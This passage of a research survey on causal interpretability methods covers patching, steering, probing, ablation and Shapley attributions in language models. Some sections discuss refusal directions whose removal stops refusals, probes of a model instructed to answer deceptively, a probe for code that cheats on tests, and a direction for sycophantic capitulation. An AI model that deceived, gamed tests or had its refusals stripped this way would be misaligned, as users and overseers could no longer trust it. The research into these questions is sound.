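| A or B is on | turns the output on | no effect |

Pearl's patient is an example of the first row, with the drug and the aspirin as A and B. In the notation for mediation, noising lowers the output by the total effect minus the natural direct effect, whereas denoising raises it by the natural indirect effect. The two are equal only if the mediator has the same effect whichever prompt supplies the rest of the activations. Vig and colleagues compared the two quantities for every head and sentence in their attention experiment. A fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variance,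 so noising and denoising a head had similar effects there. A researcher can't assume the same of another task without running both experiments.

Sufficiency is also easier to establish for components near the output. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Noising shows that both components are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. A report that the neuron is sufficient would therefore be true but would omit the head's role in the mechanism.

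Ordinary patching also doesn't show which path an effect takes. Component A might act on the output through component B, or it might act directly while B takes A as input and adjusts the strength of the signal. In path patching, the experimenter sends the changed value of A to only one chosen component and the old value to every other component. Pearl had defined effects along selected paths in the same way.

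*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, offers noising as a measure of necessity and denoising as a measure of sufficiency. Necessity and sufficiency here are relative to the prompts and replacement values used in the experiment. Noising can miss a component that matters if another component compensates for it, and ablation, which uses a different replacement value, can give a different result.

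### Control without use

In steering, the experimenter adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes with α. The null hypothesis is that the behaviour doesn't change. Rejecting it shows that v can control the behaviour, but not that the model uses v to control the behaviour without the intervention, since adding v may produce activations that no input produces.

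*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how the same problem can arise when researchers patch a single direction. The direction may combine two unrelated parts: one that varies with the concept but does not affect the output, and one that affects the output but has nothing to do with the concept.

Patching along a direction can change a model's output even when the layer does not transmit the effect being studied. Suppose a layer has two activations, (h₁, h₂), and later layers use only h₂. The activations are (1, 0) on prompts with a positive tone and (−1, 0) on prompts with a negative tone. Since h₂ is always 0, this layer contributes nothing to the model's response to tone. To patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the experimenter changes the negative prompt's activations until their projection on the diagonal matches the positive prompt's. The result is (−1, 0)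 + (1, 1) = (0, 1). Now h₂ is 1, so the output changes.

The diagonal direction predicts tone perfectly, and patching it changes the output, yet the model never uses this layer to respond to tone. Patching both numbers at once shows this, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) and the output stays the same. If patching part of a layer changes the output but patching the whole layer does not, there is reason to doubt that the model uses that part.

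The steering experiment is enough to support the claim that a model *can* be steered towards refusal. Claiming that it normally refuses *because of* the direction also requires evidence that ordinary prompts change the model's position along that direction, and that these changes affect refusal. Joshi and colleagues would also want the vector to work on other kinds of prompts and to leave unrelated behaviour alone.

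### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues organize such claims with Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one. Let h be the activations at some layer, let y record whether the model refuses, and let "do" mean that the experimenter sets a value. Their refusal example then becomes:

| Rung | Question | What a positive answer supports |
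|---|---|---|
| Association | Does p(y ∣ h) differ from p(y)? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. |
| Intervention | Does p(y ∣ do(h := h′)) differ from p(y)? | Setting h to h′ changes the refusal rate under the tested conditions. |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model gave harmful help, would it have refused if h had been h′? | Setting h to h′ would have caused a refusal on this run. |

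They also list common claims that go beyond their evidence. Some are mistakes about the rung, and others concern how many explanations fit the same result.

| Evidence | Claim that goes too far | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a concept. | The model computes with the concept. | The concept can be decoded. |
| Changing a circuit changes the behaviour. | This is *the* circuit for the behaviour. | This circuit affects the behaviour, and others may too. |
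| Some inputs have large gradients. | The mechanism operates on all inputs. | The output is sensitive at those inputs. |
| A probe finds one predictive direction. | The concept lies along that direction. | The direction may be one part of a larger subspace. |
| A component restores the behaviour. | The behaviour needs the component. | The component is sufficient under that intervention. |

In their survey of 186 claims, 41.1% were one rung too strong and 12.4% were two. The typical one-rung case was a patching result described with words such as "performs" or "the circuit". The problem was about as common in the rest of the papers (52.9% of claims) as in the abstracts (53.3%), so lack of space doesn't seem to be the reason.

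The coding rules are open to question because they put "encodes" and "the circuit" on the counterfactual rung, though neither phrase is clearly a claim about what would have happened on a particular input. "Encodes" may mean only that a probe can decode something, and "the circuit" suggests that there is just one. Joshi and colleagues write elsewhere that the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is not a mismatch of rungs. The survey is better evidence that the wording is ambiguous than that researchers often make counterfactual claims.

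### Counterfactuals in a deterministic network

Joshi and colleagues hold that patching normally reaches only the second rung. They illustrate the third with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have answered if layer 5 had taken the value it takes on "The Colosseum is in"? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the observed run to infer the unobserved factors that helped to produce the outcome.
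2. Action: set layer 5 to the new value.
3. Prediction: work out the result with those factors unchanged.

In their view, patching carries out the second step, but the first and third steps require a structural model of how the variables determine one another, which patching lacks.

The hard part of answering a counterfactual about a patient is abduction, because nobody can list everything about a person's body that influenced their recovery. A network whose weights and input are known has no such hidden factors. Its functions are the structural model, and Mueller and colleagues treat them that way. If overwriting layer 5 on the same prompt gives "Rome", then "Rome" is the counterfactual output for that prompt and replacement value.

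A published average, such as a 30-percentage-point change in the refusal rate, doesn't show which prompts got a different response. The researcher has to run each prompt to compute the average, so keeping the individual results is enough to tell whether each response changed.

The refusal question is harder in one respect, because it asks which change *would have* caused a refusal. One successful run verifies a proposed change, but showing that no change of a certain kind would have worked may require an endless search. Some changes also cause a refusal without showing why the model didn't refuse originally. For example, replacing all the activations in the last layer with those from a refused prompt will make the model begin a refusal whatever went wrong earlier, so an investigator has to say in advance which replacements count.

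The network's functions also don't determine everything that should stay fixed. The experimenter has to decide whether to reuse the same random draws when the chatbot picks its words. In a conversation, a different reply might have led the user to write something else, and running a copy of the network can't show what the user would have written.

Changing a concept in isolation also remains a problem. The question "Would the model have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful?" leaves open which activations to substitute. Activations from a harmful prompt may differ from the original in topic, length and tone as well as in harmfulness, and two reasonable choices of prompt may give opposite answers. Each run would correctly show the effect of its own replacement, but deciding which replacement amounts to recognizing harm requires separate evidence about what the activations mean.

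## Whether decoded information is also used

Nearly everyone accepts that a probe can decode information the model never uses. People disagree about how often this happens, and so about how much a successful probe should raise our confidence that the model uses the information. Optimists can point to research on refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found one direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and removing that direction stops the model refusing. Sceptics reply that networks carry a great deal of information they don't use.

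A probe's success at decoding a property is evidence that the model uses that property only if used properties are decodable more often than unused ones. If both kinds are almost always decodable, a high probe score is very weak evidence of use.

### Properties the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then probed the networks for the tense of the main verb. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense correctly 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

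Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. In a further experiment, the task was to determine whether two artificial strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings, and probes detected it well above chance, although less well in smaller networks.

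A network can keep information it doesn't need for its task. It is less clear how far this applies to large language models, because their task is to predict the next word of almost any text, and most properties of a text can help with that.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from the activations of BERT and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words:

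1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the last layer's activations.
2. Project the activations so that the directions the classifier relied on disappear.
3. Repeat with new classifiers until none beats the most common label by more than one percentage point.
4. Pass the altered activations to the word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly.

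| Property | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the commonest label | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
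| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a model's word predictions depended heavily on parts of speech and not at all on phrase boundaries, although probes could decode both. They also found no significant correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property harmed the predictions (p = 0.871).

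Phrase boundaries are a good counterexample to the rule that decodable information is always used. The lack of correlation between decoding accuracy and the damage from removal is much weaker evidence. It is based on raw accuracies, even though always guessing the most common label is right 86% of the time for named entities and 11% of the time for grammatical relations. Subtracting that baseline changes the rank correlation to 0.77, but the six properties tested are too few to establish either figure. The result for grammatical relations is also hard to interpret because the procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random dimensions did nearly as much harm.

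Even the counterexample depends on the inputs. The table covers words BERT could see, although BERT was trained to fill in hidden ones. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. An earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and removing them at the last layer would not reveal this.

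### A truth probe split into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of a probe separately. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true or false. At layer 20, an existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then rewrote the activations h with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. If fᵢ is how active feature i is and dᵢ is its direction, h is approximately the sum of all the fᵢdᵢ, and the probe's score is approximately

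w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w·dᵢ).

One ranking ordered the features by alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|. The other ordered them by the average absolute gradient, with respect to fᵢ, of the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, and the rank correlation over all features was 0.10.

Tiwari and colleagues then ablated features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing groups of features that ranked highly only on the probe's list flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed, with 12.2% of answers flipped for the shared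 features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

The first of two problems with reading this as a gap between what the probe reads and what the model uses is that |w·dᵢ| ignores the feature's activation, fᵢ. A feature that is off adds nothing to the probe's score, however well it aligns with the probe, and ablating it has no effect. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features by how much they contributed to the score.

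| Group of 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that contributed most to the probe's score also flipped the most answers, as we would expect if probes find information the model uses. Part of the original gap may therefore come from well-aligned features that were rarely active. It can't all come from them, because ablating the best-aligned group removed 13.9% of the activation's length on average, more than twice as much as ablating the shared group. Rarely active features can still be important. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that, in three of four autoencoder designs, features that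 fired less often were more likely to have causal effects.

The second problem is that the selection method favored the shared group. Tiwari and colleagues chose it partly by the gradient of the same True/False score that determines whether an answer flips, and they excluded high-gradient features from the probe-only group. Testing on new statements doesn't remove that advantage. But features chosen by gradient alone flipped only 5.4% of answers, and also requiring alignment with the probe more than doubled that share, so the probe did help to find features that affect the answers.

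Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction was causal, as Tiwari and colleagues state. Their finding concerns which features carry this effect and is not an example of decoded information going unused.

Whether the direction should be called "truth" is a separate question, as it was for Jayabahu's perfectly aliased labels. The model's answer flipped on 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features seem to push the model towards the word "True", whether or not the statement is true.

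The results come from one model, one layer and one main task. The method failed altogether on a second probe, which detects code that cheats on its tests. The autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal, so ablating the autoencoder's features left the probe's real predictions almost unchanged.

### Output language

The link between decoding information and controlling output with it is much clearer for the language a model writes in. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) recorded activations on translated sentence pairs and took the principal component that best separated the two languages. Srivastav then added that direction to the activations while the model wrote, and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length.

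| Qwen 3.5-2B | Share of Chinese characters, language direction | Share of Chinese characters, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steering from English to Chinese | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Steering from Chinese to English | 0.001 | 0.866 |

Without steering, the share was almost zero for English prompts and 0.890 for Chinese ones. The random directions barely changed the share, so the switch was not a general reaction to disturbed activations. In four larger models (8 to 12 billion parameters), Srivastav found at least one combination of layer and steering strength that gave complete control in each direction.

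This is strong evidence that the direction can control the output language, but weaker evidence that the model ordinarily relies on it. The English-to-Chinese result used a push five times as large as the average distance between the languages. When Srivastav removed the direction instead, Chinese output stayed near its baseline in the early and middle layers and fell to 0.176 only at the last layer. Srivastav concludes that the direction is useful but not strictly necessary. Random directions also shifted some larger Qwen models towards English.

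Decoded information about language is more likely to be used, because the label describes the words the model is about to write as well as the prompt. Galeone and colleagues found the same with output format. Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its JSON in code-block marks, and a single vector both detected the wrapping and removed it on every query. None of 100 random directions removed it.

### Accurate probes that steer badly

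The same small Gemma model gave the opposite result for invented places and people. A probe perfectly separated questions about invented names from questions about real ones (AUROC 1.000). Yet adding the difference between the average activations for invented and real names made the model refuse less often and fabricate more.

Such information may still be used. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors that each worked almost perfectly, but the cosine between their directions was only 0.11, so the failure of any one direction would not settle whether the information is used. Llama 3.2 1B also refused the questions about invented names and answered those about real ones. The distinction must therefore reach its output somehow, even though the detection direction they built for Llama was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. These experiments are small, mostly with 20 to 55 questions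 per condition.

A two-activation example shows how a perfect probe can fail to steer a model that does use the property. Let z be the property, equal to 1 or −1, and let n be unrelated noise:

h₁ = z + n,  h₂ = n,  y = h₁ + h₂.

Suppose a model has two activations, h₁ = z + n and h₂ = n, where z is −1 or 1 and n is noise independent of z, and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers z exactly. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) to the activations doesn't change y, because h₁ and h₂ change by equal and opposite amounts. But y does depend on z, since y = z + 2n and changing z from −1 to 1 raises y by 2. The difference between the average activations for the two values of z points along (1, 0), and adding this difference to the activations does change y.

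Something similar may explain a result in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026). In Llama-3.1-70B, a probe separated states that precede code from states that precede reasoning with an AUROC of 1.000. Steering with the probe's weights still left an average of 1.235 tool uses per maths problem. Steering with the difference between the two groups' average states, scaled to the same length, reduced this to 0.235.

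Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested how much of the problem lies in the choice of direction. They studied 50 concepts in four models and measured a concept by the total probability p of words associated with it. For a small push v, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv),

where J contains the derivatives of the output scores, r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others, and the standard deviations and correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor measures whether the push moves the output at all. The second is small when the context leaves the concept little room to become more likely, and the third depends on whether the push favours the right words. A low first factor cut the effect by 84%, a low second factor cut it by 95%, and a low third factor could reverse it.

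The later layers responded strongly to only a few dozen directions, around 1% of the available dimensions. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to such directions, median steering scores rose by 17% in Llama and by 118% in Gemma, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Directions that affect the output therefore contained most of the information that the ordinary probes could detect. The ordinary probes' weak steering is poor evidence that the models did not use the concepts.

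### Features that track inputs and features that affect outputs

Sparse-autoencoder features raise the same issue, because researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words with the largest values when the feature's direction is multiplied by the model's output weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating words that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the rank and probability of a listed word.

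Among 6,800 features in two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the early layers, and output scores were high in the late ones. One early feature, which responded to the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Amplifying a late feature with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 made the model write fluently about hair.

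A feature that changed a text's tone without favouring particular words could score low on both measures, so the measures don't divide all features into two kinds. They are still useful for choosing which features to steer with. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over a benchmark's published scores, but the gain was smaller in their own rerun, where dropping features with low output scores raised the steering score by 86% at one layer (from 0.293 to 0.546) and by 21% at another (from 0.387 to 0.470). *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the features with the highest activation statistics are not the best ones to steer with.

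More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores computed from activations and outputs alone generally can't determine an intervention's effect. Let F be the function from activations to output, and let ζ be a direction along which the observed activations never vary. For any observed activation x₁, the function

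F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

agrees with F on every observed input. But an intervention that moves the activations along ζ has a different effect under the two functions, and a suitable choice of ζ can make that effect as large as one likes, in either direction.

Access to the network removes the ambiguity, since a gradient shows how the real F responds. In four pairs of models and autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted the sign of a single feature's ablation effect in 91% to 97% of cases with a nonzero effect, while linear probes did so in 17% to 35%. The probes' figure may be so low partly because they read only the last word, so they predict no change when a feature is active only at earlier words.

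### A rate over many concepts

The successes and failures so far don't show how often models use decoded information, because researchers often picked the cases for their contrast. A few studies instead test whether better decoding goes with larger effects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They fixed their hypotheses and a minimum AUROC of 0.70 before collecting data.

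| Model | AUROC | Change in abandoned answers after ablation, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters. Three models are weak evidence for this, and the interval for the smallest one includes the effect found in Qwen2.5-7B.

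*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers broader evidence. In five models, how well a concept could be decoded through the model's own output weights predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Steering failed for concepts that only a more flexible decoder could find in the middle layers. This fits the successes with language and format, but decoding through the output weights is already close to measuring an effect on the output. Steering can also work when this decoding fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), adding a vector made a Llama model name a word's first letter with 96.0% accuracy, although decoding the activations through the output weights gave the answer only 4.7% of the time.

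The choice of intervention can also affect whether decoded information appears to be used. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that steering could not correct medical errors that a probe could detect. Erasing the probed information still lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, so a steering test alone would have missed its role.

To settle the disagreement, researchers would measure the share of decodable concepts that pass one intervention test, across many concepts and models. They would fix the concepts, models and decoding threshold in advance. For each concept, they would take pairs of natural inputs that differ in it and swap only the part of the activations that carries the concept. The concept would pass if a behaviour chosen beforehand changed more than it did after random swaps that moved the activations equally far.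 Researchers would choose the layer using one set of prompts and report the result on another.

To measure what a successful probe adds, researchers would need to compare the share of concepts that pass a test of whether the model uses them, between concepts that probes decode and concepts that probes fail to decode. Shafran and Geva come closest to this in scale, but they report median steering scores, not pass rates. Their 50 concepts in four models would make 200 trials, enough to estimate a pass rate near 60% to within about seven percentage points if the trials were independent. Results for the same concept in four similar models are unlikely to be independent, so the real margin would be wider.

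## Correlated features and unusual activations

Two activations may rise and fall together on every input. If an experimenter replaces only one of them, the network enters a state that no input produces. Some researchers think a test should use only combinations of activations that real inputs produce, because a model's response to any other combination is poor evidence of how it normally works. Others reply that an experimenter can find out which of two correlated features a model uses only by changing one and leaving the other alone.

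### Shapley values and the missing features

The disagreement is clearest over Shapley values, which average what a feature adds to every group of the other features. Computing them involves running the model with only some features known, but the model needs a value for every feature, so the analyst fills in the rest at random. For conditional Shapley values, the analyst draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones, so the combinations are realistic. For interventional Shapley values, the analyst draws them without regard to the known ones, which can produce combinations that never occur.

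Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version with a model that outputs its first feature, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always have the same value.

| Known features | Average output, conditional | Average output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | x₁ | x₁ |
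| x₂ | x₂ | 1/2 |
| Both | x₁ | x₁ |

The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when x₁ is already included. When both features are 1, this is ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼ in the conditional version and 0 in the interventional one. Since the model ignores x₂, 0 is the right answer for a claim about the model. Janzing and colleagues treat the model's numerical inputs as causes of its output, regardless of how the corresponding real-world features arose. An analyst can change one of these inputs without knowing how the real features affect one another.

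Defenders of the conditional version object to the inputs this creates. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) shows handwritten digits with some pixels spliced in from other images, which resemble nothing in the data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured conditional values for risk management because interventional ones can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. However, *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds the conditional version highly sensitive to sparse data, since few examples may share any particular combination of known values.

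In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, but a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug's success cares little which of several correlated genes one model happened to use.

In their loan experiment, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley value, replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages, and measured how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a logistic regression like theirs, a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the replacement lowers the log-odds. In the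 gene experiment, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the conditional ranking identified more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did.

The response variable is the model's output in one experiment and the drug response in the other. A claim about what a network uses concerns the network's output, so the argument supports using interventional values. Conditional values could still help an auditor detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature its developers left out. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years without using body mass index, the conditional values gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model did use.

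### Permutation and extrapolation

All of these models were linear, and a linear model applies the same weights to realistic and unrealistic inputs. More flexible models can behave differently where they had no training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied permutation importance in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. This method shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows. If a medical dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates records of pregnant men, and the score depends on what the model predicts for them.

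In the main simulation, ten features had known coefficients and two of them had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 examples ranked this pair above three other features with the same coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order. A simpler case, in which the response depended only on x₁ but x₂ was strongly correlated with it, shows why. The forest's predictions varied with x₁ alone where there were data, but with both features in the empty regions where one is high and the other low. Shuffling moves many examples into those regions.

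The importance score for x₂ correctly describes the forest, because the forest's function does depend on x₂ in the empty regions. But the score is wrong as a measure of what affects the response in the world, and it isn't evidence that x₂ affects the forest's predictions on realistic examples.

We can reproduce both sides of the dispute by adding one term to the five-activation network:

y = a + c·d + clip(e, −1, 1) + k(a − b).

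Since a always equals b, the new term is zero on every input and k has no effect on the network's normal outputs. If k = 0, the network reads a and ignores b. If k = −1, it reads b and ignores a. Patching can distinguish these two networks and observation can't, which is the best argument for intervening on one correlated feature at a time. But if k = 10, patching in the opposite value of a alone changes the output by 22, and patching b alone changes it by 20. Changing Z in the input, which reverses both, changes the output by only 2. The large effects are real, but they come from a term that never contributes to a normal output, and training on normal inputs would do nothing to keep k small.

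Hooker and Mentch recommend removing the feature and retraining the model, or shuffling the feature only among examples with similar values of the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes conditional methods, including a version of knockoffs. Retraining shows whether a model could perform well without the feature, but not whether the existing model uses it.

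### Four ablations and four null hypotheses

An experimenter who ablates part of a network has to choose what to put in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual choices and proposes a new one. Each choice has a different null hypothesis.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The model does as well with zero as with the real values. |
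| Mean | The average over the task's inputs | The model does as well with the average. |
| Resample | The value from another input, drawn at random | The model does as well with some other input's value. |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | At least one constant does as well as the real values. |

A few networks with one activation each are enough to distinguish them. The numbers below are the average squared change in the output y. Where h varies, it is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

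| Network | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h is always 5, y = h | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h is 1 or −1, y = h² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h is 1 or −1, y = h | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first network, zero ablation removes a constant that carries no information about the input. In the second, y is 1 on every input, so the variation in h doesn't affect it. Mean ablation still changes the output, because it sets h to its average of 0, a value that h never takes.

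Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information about the input that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, either by making the model treat one input as another or by creating a conflict with the activations that remain. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete everything the activation carried about the particular input, so they should differ only in how much spoofing they add, with the optimal constant adding the least.

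On the name-completion task in GPT-2, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the importance that the older methods measured therefore came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation could not have done more damage than the other methods, because Li and Janson choose its constant to do the least damage. But if every prompt in the task calls for a name, a constant that means "answer with a name" will preserve that part of the computation, and the component's measured importance will not include it.

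### Ablations that change the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the choice of ablation can reverse the conclusion about whether a connection is necessary. They studied a small transformer compiled from a written program, so its true algorithm is known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only each character's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection appears necessary, but resampling from another input puts the same information back and makes the connection appear unnecessary.

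Earlier researchers had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit when they tested search algorithms that used resampling, so the algorithms seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also used resampling to define the correct circuit, all three algorithms found it perfectly.

The choice also affects the scores of circuits in trained models. The original paper on the best-known circuit for name completion in GPT-2 reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied the replacement values, the positions, and whether they ablated whole components or the connections between them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. They suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for those who take that decision as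 given.

In other comparisons, the choice of ablation method mattered less. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five attention heads most important for maths word problems in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads lowered it by only 6.0%. *Beyond Importance* (2026) reports that the same group of components in GPT-2 Small ranked first for factual recall under zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between inputs, though the sizes of the effects differed.

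*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is less reassuring. Mean-ablating a set of heads associated with reasoning reduced performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean-ablating a set of heads from the base model. The researchers then used zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test and interpreted its results only as evidence of what happens when the heads are completely off. This restriction matters because a difference that appears only under zero ablation may come from the heads' average output rather than anything they compute about a particular problem.

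### How far patched activations stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how unusual the resulting activations are. They tested three techniques on language models: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions that a search procedure learned. In all three cases, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than comparable sets of natural activations were from each other.

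They also proved that patching individual coordinates is guaranteed to stay within the natural set only if every value of each coordinate can occur with every combination of values of the others. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc.

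Moving activations outside the natural set does no harm if the later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the difference affects the answer. Inputs of class A switch on one of two hidden units, inputs of class B switch on none, and the network answers "A" whenever the hidden units' total activation is positive. A patch that adds the difference between the class averages changes the answer to "A" for both kinds of B input. For one kind, the answer changes only because the patch switches on a third unit that no natural input activates. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would think the patch had worked as intended.

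The damage can also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patch gives "A" when a context variable is below 0.75. Above 0.75, it gives a third answer, "C", which natural inputs produce only when the variable exceeds 1.25. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing a patch in several contexts.

One safeguard they suggest is to move the patched activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. This switches off the third unit in the small network, but averaging natural activations can produce an unnatural one. Here the result is the midpoint between the two kinds of A input, which the network doesn't classify as "A" either.

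There is less evidence that this changes conclusions about real language models. Zhang and Nanda give one example from name completion in GPT-2. When they corrupted prompts with random noise, one attention head appeared to harm performance, although earlier work had shown that it helps. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, so the noise had probably broken the mechanism they were trying to study. The head did not appear harmful when they replaced words instead of adding noise.

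Grant and colleagues also trained the direction search with a penalty on distance from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced this distance without lowering the success rate of the swaps. In artificial data, directions with a smaller distance in training worked better on new classes, and the distance explained 73% of the variance in their success. This suggests that staying close to natural activations is worthwhile, but Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

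### When the readings agree

The choice of test matters less when different readings of "uses" must give the same answer. Raskutti and colleagues prove four results about when this happens. One involves a predictive reading, under which a feature is irrelevant if the best predictor without it is as accurate as the best predictor with it.

| Readings | Condition |
|---|---|
| Conditional dependence and dependence of the function | The response is an exact function of the features, and the feature can still vary once the others are known. |
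| Conditional dependence and predictive value | The class of predictors is rich enough to include the true distribution of the response, and the loss rewards predicting that whole distribution. |
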